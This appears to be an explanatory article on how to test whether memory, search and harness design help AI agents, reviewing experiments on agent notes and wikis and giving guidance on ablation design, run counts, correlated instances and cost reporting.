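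Anthropic also varied the instructions for this task, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory, so their notes about what worked must have mattered too. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to, but Sonnet 4.6 often did not open its notes at all. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its explanations for wrong answers nearly doubled its score. Testing these two instructions separately would show whether the change in retrieving notes or the change in writing them helped.

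After about 10,000 steps in the game Pokémon Red, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge, while the newer Claude Fable 5 had 9 files and four badges. Sonnet recorded every battle and item, and much of this soon became outdated. Fable mostly recorded plans and rules that the screen did not show. But Fable is a much stronger model, so this comparison doesn't show how much its notes helped. Giving each model the other's notes would be a better test.

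Another Pokémon experiment changed the agent's notes but kept the same model. The agent had recorded the wrong location for a building near Mt. Moon, so it repeatedly fell down a one-way slope and had to restart the crossing. Dreaming compared the note with the session log and corrected it. The agent crossed the mountain and reached the next city with the corrected note, but fell three times and never got there with the original. This shows that a raw log can reveal an error and that fixing one note can change what an agent does, but one case doesn't show how often dreaming corrects errors or introduces them.

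The legal experiments tested a wiki, a set of linked pages that agents had written about the documents. On 24 questions about corporate acquisitions, more than half of which required information from several files, an agent with the wiki scored 87% and one with search alone scored 73%. The wiki did not clearly help in a drafting task where single documents contained most of the answers. In another case, agents turned 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki.

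A third drafting task shows how reorganizing can lose information. Several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table, overwrote one another's work and left terms out. A legal brief based on this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts (72%). Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted its terms word for word. Coverage rose, but Claude had revised the instructions using failures from this same task, so a new set of contracts would be a fairer test.

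### What 25 questions can establish

The largest wiki experiment used about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki over 128 sessions, and Anthropic tested it with 25 questions about the company's documents. Both 机器之心 and Park report that answers using both the wiki and search met 61% of the grading criteria, versus 53% with search alone. Answers using only the wiki met 48% at best.

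The 8-point advantage is equivalent to answering two more of the 25 questions perfectly. Whether it would hold for other questions depends on how much the difference varies between questions. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±12 points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 19 points. Counting each grading criterion as a separate test would make the result look more certain than it is, because one good search can satisfy several criteria for the same question.

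The effect of building a larger wiki is more convincing. With the wiki alone, the score rose from 13% after 2 sessions to 48% after 128. This shows that agents put useful information into the wiki, but it doesn't show that the wiki is better than search.

Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building the wiki used tokens too. If each session used an average of a million tokens, for example, it would take 6,400 questions for the wiki to save tokens overall. The wiki could be worthwhile sooner if better or faster answers mattered more than token use.

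### Reorganized notes or complete logs

Researchers disagree about whether agents should reorganize their experience in advance or keep complete logs and search them later. The argument for reorganizing is that logs grow without limit and a lesson may depend on evidence from many sessions. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household. A memory about using a desk lamp became more general as the agent succeeded with different objects, while the details of an ordinary task with a remote control faded. This is good as long as no later task needs those details.

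In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) argues for keeping complete logs so that an agent can search them and decide what is relevant once it knows the question. He reports that agents that could query their own event logs matched or beat specialised systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming did not further improve strong models' results. Kumar works for Hatchery, a vendor, so these results also need independent checks. In Continual Learning Bench, no dedicated memory system clearly beat using the full history.

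Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence against frequent rewriting. They also compared two ways of writing lessons from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model still solved every puzzle when it summarised all the solutions at once, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. Both methods started from the same correct solutions, so the updates must have caused the drop.

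In other tests, memory helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as examples accumulated. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with summarised procedures succeeded 64% of the time after 8 examples but only 20% after 128, the same as without memory. Success did not decline this way with raw records. Zhang and colleagues also found that one procedure led the agent to keep clicking through results instead of buying, and that removing it raised the success rate. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length does not explain the decline.

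Agents that managed their own notes showed a similar pattern on generated puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Highest score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper says every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that level. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates the rise and the later fall. GPT-5.5's initial rise of 2 points, for example, could easily be chance.

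An ablation with GPT-5.4 shows more about which part of the update does the damage.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with old ones hidden during the update | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records | 76.6% |

Much of the damage seems to come from old mistakes influencing new lessons, even when the model leaves the old text unchanged. Preventing rewriting recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best methods. Also hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones recovered another 20. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures suggest otherwise. Allowing the model to delete lessons helped as well, probably because it could remove some of the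 bad ones.

On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded most often with all the raw records (90%), compared with 58% to 85% with the four kinds of summarised lessons and 54% without memory. But on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with one kind of lesson (74%) than with all the raw records (66%).

These experiments put the whole memory in the context, so they do not test how well an agent searches a log too large to fit. An agent could not read all 420 million tokens of the Stainless files at once, and in that experiment the wiki worked best when the agent could also search the original files. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some summaries, and Kumar proposes building organized views on top of a log that never changes. Both sides would therefore keep the original records, which lets an agent check a doubtful note against what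 happened.

It is still unclear when summaries help enough to justify the extra computation. Researchers could test the same agent with log search, with reorganized notes, and with both, and repeat the comparison as the log grows. They would need to score the agent on later tasks as well as on questions about the past, and count the tokens used for reorganizing.

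## How to design an ablation that separates model, memory, search and harness

The table lists the control that isolates each part of an agent in an ablation, and what the comparison still can't separate.

| Factor | Control | What the control can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another model in the same harness, with the same tools and limits | The model's ability, how well it suits the harness, and the quality of the notes it writes |
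| Memory | The reset control: the same agent with its memory wiped before each instance | What the notes contain and the effect of having more text in the context |
| Information search | The same agent without search tools | The facts found and the extra turns and tokens spent finding them |
| Solution search | Independent attempts with the same token budget and the same rule for choosing an answer | Learning from earlier attempts and continuing unfinished work |
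| Harness | The same model in a minimal harness with the same tools and memory | All the other differences between the two programs |

Some of the remaining confounds need a second control. For example, giving each model the other's notes would separate a model's ability from the quality of the notes it writes.

Each control also holds the other factors at one setting, and the result may differ at other settings. Researchers have to test the factors in combination to see whether it does.

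### Four combinations of memory and search

The scores in this example are invented. An agent answers questions about a company's database. It can keep notes between questions (memory), look things up in the company's documents (information search), do both or do neither. Testing every combination is called a factorial ablation.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 20 | 38 |
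| With memory | 26 | 40 |

Adding memory alone raises the score by 6 points (from 20 to 26), but removing it from the full system lowers the score by only 2 (from 40 to 38). Adding search alone raises the score by 18 points (from 20 to 38), and removing it from the full system lowers the score by 14 (from 40 to 26).

If memory and search contributed independently, the full system would score 20 + 6 + 18, or 44. It scores 4 points less, and this difference is the interaction:

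40 − 38 − 26 + 20 = −4.

A negative interaction often means that two parts provide some of the same benefit. For example, a note that prices are in cents is less useful to an agent that can look up the same fact in the documents.

A positive interaction means that the parts help each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an example from a 9-billion-parameter model whose harness included a ledger and a file of lessons. With the ledger alone, the model scored about the same as with no harness features, but with both it scored 0.092 higher on held-out tasks. Testing the ledger by itself would have made it look useless, yet removing it and the controls that depended on it from the full harness lowered the held-out score by 0.145.

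Memory and search can also interact through the notes. An agent with search writes down what it finds, so turning search off changes its notes as well as its tools. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by building a memory once and then changing only which parts of it the agent can use. In the database example, researchers could give the full agent's notes to the agent without search. If its score rose well above 26, part of search's value would come from producing better notes.

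### Averaging the credit

Researchers can give each part a single figure by averaging its contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts. If they add memory first, memory contributes 6 points and search contributes 14. If they add search first, search contributes 18 and memory contributes 2. The averages are 4 points for memory and 16 for search, which add up to the 20-point difference between the bare agent and the full system.

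This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. It doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. In the example, turning memory on or off never changes the score by exactly 4 points. A team whose agent will always have search should use the 2-point figure.

The average also gives both orders equal weight, even if nobody would ever build the agent with memory but no search. It also depends on how researchers divide the system into parts. Counting web search and document search as separate parts could change how much credit memory gets, even though the agent is the same.

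An average can also hide a reversal. If memory raised the score by 6 points without search and lowered it by 6 points with search, its average effect would be zero even though it mattered in both cases. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports apparent reversals in a small model answering questions that require several facts. Instructions to reason in a fixed format lowered the score of an agent with tools by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, but raised it by about 0.09 when the agent also had prompts for planning and reflection. Both figures come from a single run, so they illustrate a reversal but are weak evidence of one.

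A full factorial ablation of n parts tests 2ⁿ combinations, so each added part doubles the number of runs. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a test of all 16 combinations of four parts, and Liu tested all 32 combinations of five. With more parts, researchers can estimate each part's average contribution from a random sample of the orders in which parts are added, as *AgentSHAP* (2025) does for an agent's tools.

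Another way to save money is to test only the most informative combinations. Asawa and colleagues concluded that running every model with every memory system would cost thousands of dollars more. Instead, they compared models by running several of them with full history, and compared memory systems by running most of them with GPT-5.4. This design can't show whether the best memory system depends on the model.

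### How ablations mislead

If researchers remove a tool but leave its instructions in the prompt, the agent may waste turns trying to use it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in its planning test by removing the planning tool along with the tool's instructions and reminders.

Even completely removing a tool can distort an ablation, because the model may still call tools that appeared in its training data. When Fan and colleagues replaced an agent's file and search tools with a bare command line, their smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed. On one set of tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls, and its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%. Much of that drop may have come from the aborted runs rather than from the tasks being harder without the tools. Researchers can check the logs for calls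 to missing tools and make the harness answer them with a list of the available tools.

Two controls help isolate the effect of memory. One has an empty notes folder, and the other has no folder and no instructions about notes. Comparing the full agent with the empty-folder control shows what the saved notes contribute. Comparing the two controls shows whether the memory software helps or hurts before it has stored anything.

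Removing a component often also shortens the prompt. In the ablations from *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, removing the topic component cut the average final request from 18,570 tokens to 4,670, while removing the links between memories left it at 18,560. If the score changes when the topic component is removed, the cause could be the lost information or the shorter prompt. Filling the gap with irrelevant text of the same length, like the placebo notes described earlier, would separate these two effects.

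The padding has to replace only the part under test. Liu found that agents with two real components scored 0.198 on average, while agents given the same amount of meaningless text scored 0.031, about as low as an agent with no components. The benefit of the real components therefore can't be explained by the added length alone. But this comparison doesn't show whether the extra text harmed agents that had tools. A better control would give an agent both its tools and padding.

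The token limit can also determine how much a part of the agent matters. Fan and colleagues compared agents that shortened their history with agents that stopped when the context window was full. On a set of software repairs, shortening the history raised the success rate by 35.7 percentage points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with 128,000. An ablation should therefore use the limit the agent will have in practice.

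Tuning only the full system makes removing any part look more harmful. *Harness^2* (2026) used an automatic procedure to tune a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the average score from 72.4 to 80.8. It then removed one group of parts at a time without retuning the rest. The score fell by 5.3 points without skills, 3.7 without scripts and 1.5 without the prompt changes. These losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the total improvement of 8.4. Chance could explain the excess, but the remaining parts may also have depended on the missing ones. Retuning without scripts, for example, might have produced other ways to do the same work.

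Removing a component can exaggerate how much a system would lose if its developers had designed it without that component. In *Harness-Search* (2026), removing the memory component from a team of search agents lowered recall (the share of relevant material found) from 57.8% to 44.7%, a loss of 13.1 points. But a simpler design, a single agent with the relevant operations available as tools, reached 54.4%, which is 3.4 points below the full team.

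A fair ablation gives each version under test the same number of tuning rounds on development tasks, then tests them all on new tasks. If that costs too much, the researchers should report the result as the performance lost by removing a part from a finished system, not as the part's value.

An ablation also fails if the scores are too close to the minimum or maximum. In Liu's experiment, the tool component included the command for submitting an answer. All 16 combinations without that component scored below 0.10, so memory could show little benefit there. The interaction between Astra's harness and its reasoning setting was partly due to scores near the maximum. A short pilot can reveal both problems, so researchers can choose easier or harder tasks.

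Liu's tool component also added two abilities at once, searching and submitting an answer. Giving every arm the submission command would separate them. More generally, researchers can add an intermediate arm that makes only one of the changes. Disclosing that the changes are combined takes less work. *AgenticSTS* (2026) compares five versions of an agent and states that two neighbouring versions differ in a whole group of prompt and filter settings, so readers won't attribute the difference to one mechanism.

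Finally, the agent may not use the part being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a trial task in which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for recovering text that the harness had cut from the context, but no agent called it in 36 of 64 settings. Adding the tool didn't improve accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether recovering the text would have helped.

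Logging every use of a part reveals this problem. Jarmak recommends excluding tasks on which the agent never uses the part, and fixing this rule before anyone sees the scores. Applying the rule to pilot runs is safest, because an agent may search only when a task is going badly, and selecting the final runs in which it searched could then make search look harmful.

### How many runs are enough

A single run can suggest an effect that isn't there. Liu's experiment tested the combinations in the memory-and-search table, although its memory was only an instruction to keep track of facts within one task. In the first run, an agent with search tools scored 0.284 without memory and 0.180 with it, so memory seemed to hurt performance badly. Over ten runs, the agent averaged 0.233 without memory and 0.227 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

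If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, n runs per arm give a difference with the standard error

√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

Here ρ is the correlation between paired runs, or zero if the runs are unpaired. With a standard deviation of 10 points and 5 unpaired runs per arm, the standard error is 6.3 points. Pairing with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 2.8. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, the 95% intervals are wide, at about ±14.6 points without pairing and ±7.9 with it. In the database example, paired runs would probably reveal the value of search (14 to 18 points) but not that of memory (2 to 6 points).

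Pairing runs helps only if something they share makes both scores rise or fall together. If each pair has its own database, a hard database lowers both scores, and taking the difference removes most of that effect. But if every run uses the same questions in the same order, the scores vary mainly because of the model's random choices, so pairing gains almost nothing. An assumed correlation of 0.8 therefore needs to be checked in a pilot.

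To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

n = 16σ²(1 − ρ)/d²

runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 10, detecting 4 points takes about 100 unpaired runs per arm or 20 paired ones. Detecting 2 points takes 400 or 80. Less variable tests need far fewer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives 9 runs per agent for a 2-point difference when the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

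In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how often small comparisons give the wrong ranking. They ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the harness with the lower overall average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

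Interactions are even harder to measure, because four averages contribute error instead of two. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and there are twice as many arms. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had enough runs to detect one. Switching to a larger model raised the score by 0.0152 in one harness and by 0.0055 in another, an interaction of 0.0097 with a standard error of 0.0029. The interaction was no longer clear when they tested the same programs on flights from a later year.

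A factorial ablation estimates average effects efficiently. With 5 unpaired runs in each of the four arms, all 20 runs help estimate the average effects of both memory and search. Each estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 6.3 for a difference between two arms.

Testing more arms also raises the chance of a false positive, since four arms have six pairwise comparisons. It is best to choose the main comparison in advance and adjust the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for language-model tests, can make this adjustment automatically. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how one statistical model can cover all the arms while accounting for the questions they share.

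One way to check the analysis is to run the same agent twice and treat the results as if they came from two different systems. If the analysis often finds a significant difference, it underestimates the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

### Why the instances of a stream are not independent

One early mistake or lucky discovery in an agent's notes can lower or raise many of its later scores, so 40 questions answered in one stream are not 40 independent tests of its memory.

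Even a weak connection matters. If the scores of any two questions in a run have a correlation r, then m questions give about as much information as

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8. Treating all 40 as independent would make the standard error look less than half its true size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

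The simplest solution is to calculate one score for each complete run and treat the run as the unit of analysis. Researchers can also resample whole groups of related instances. Lenton and colleagues calculated their intervals over tasks instead of instances, which makes sense because all instances of a task share one rule. But that method doesn't fully account for a mistake in the agent's memory that affects several tasks, so it is worth repeating the whole stream as well.

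The order of instances should vary between runs, because a single order may happen to put a useful lesson first. In the web-browsing experiments of Ye and colleagues, changing the order turned a small benefit from memory into a loss. Both arms of a pair should use the same order, so that the order can't favour one of them. If the stream contains a planned change, such as a database migration, researchers can shuffle the instances before it separately from those after it. Asawa and colleagues similarly shuffled instances only within stretches where the conditions stayed the same.

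Shuffling doesn't create new data, however. Running the same 40 questions in five orders shows how much the result depends on order, but not whether it would hold for another database. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes a similar point about dividing one pool of tasks in many ways, where the standard errors show how sensitive the result is to the division, not how uncertain it is for new kinds of task.

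The choice of what to repeat can matter more than the number of repeats. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes 27 series of harness revisions. The change in score after two revisions had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across the series, so the experiment could reliably detect an average change of about 6.5 points or more. Scoring each harness version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. Even with unlimited scoring runs, the smallest detectable change would have been 2.1 points under a high estimate of the variation caused by scoring, and 5.9 points under a low estimate. If the low estimate is right, the money would be better spent on new series.

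### Reporting cost

A gain in score is hard to judge without knowing its cost. The reported cost should cover everything the agent does after it receives a task, including failed attempts, helper agents and the tokens used to write and reorganise notes. If one arm runs out of time or money more often, researchers should count those runs as failures instead of dropping them.

Token counts are worth reporting alongside dollar costs because they remain useful after prices change. The dollar costs need a date. Input that the provider has cached should have its own column because it is usually much cheaper. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another, mostly because of caching.

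Jarmak also recommends reporting development cost separately, including how many configurations the developers tried. For memory, it is also useful to report cost per instance over the stream, since keeping the full history can save money early but cost more later, as it did in Bajaj's experiment.

### A protocol for one agent

Suppose a team wants to know whether memory is worth keeping in the database agent from the invented example. The agent will always have search. One run through a 40-question stream costs $10, and the team has $200 for test runs.

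1. **Set the threshold.** The team decides that memory is worth keeping if it adds at least 6 points to the agent with search. With a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 9 paired runs, so the team plans 10.
2. **Fix everything else.** Both arms use the same versions of the model and harness, the same tools and the same token limit. The control has an empty notes folder before every question. The team records the version numbers, because a provider may update a model without notice.
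3. **Prepare the streams.** The team builds 12 databases, each with its own hidden facts and 40 questions, and sets aside two for development.
4. **Tune both arms equally.** Each arm gets three rounds of prompt changes on the development databases, and nobody looks at the test databases.
5. **Run a pilot.** On a development database, the team checks that the agent reads and writes notes, that neither arm calls missing tools, and that the scores are well away from 0 and 100. It also runs the full agent twice to get a first idea of the noise. If the scores vary more than planned, the team raises the threshold or the budget before testing.
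6. **Run the test in pairs.** The team runs both arms on the first database, then both on the second, and so on. If the money runs out early, every completed run still has a partner. A change in the provider's service is also likely to affect both arms.
7. **Analyse one difference per database.** The team reports the average of the ten differences with a 95% interval, along with the individual differences, how often the agent used its notes, and the cost of each arm.

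The $200 would also pay for testing all four combinations of memory and search on five databases. Under the same assumptions, that design would estimate the effect of memory, averaged over runs with and without search, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The ten pairs give the same standard error for the effect of memory when the agent has search. Because this agent will always have search, the pairs measure the effect the team cares about more directly. The four combinations would be better if the team were still deciding whether to include search.

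If there is more money, the next runs should be the two arms without search on the same ten databases, which would complete the factorial ablation and cost another $200. After that, the team could test placebo notes if memory helped, or expert notes if it didn't.

The next step is to test a second model with and without memory, to show whether the effect depends on the model. A second harness comes last, because it changes the most things at once and its result is the hardest to interpret.

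Suppose the ten pairs show that memory adds 2 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 6.5. The team hasn't shown that memory meets the threshold, but it hasn't ruled out a 6-point benefit. The team has little reason to keep memory for now if it makes the agent more expensive. But if memory reduces the cost by saving queries, the team could keep it for that reason alone, provided it can accept the risk of a small loss in score.
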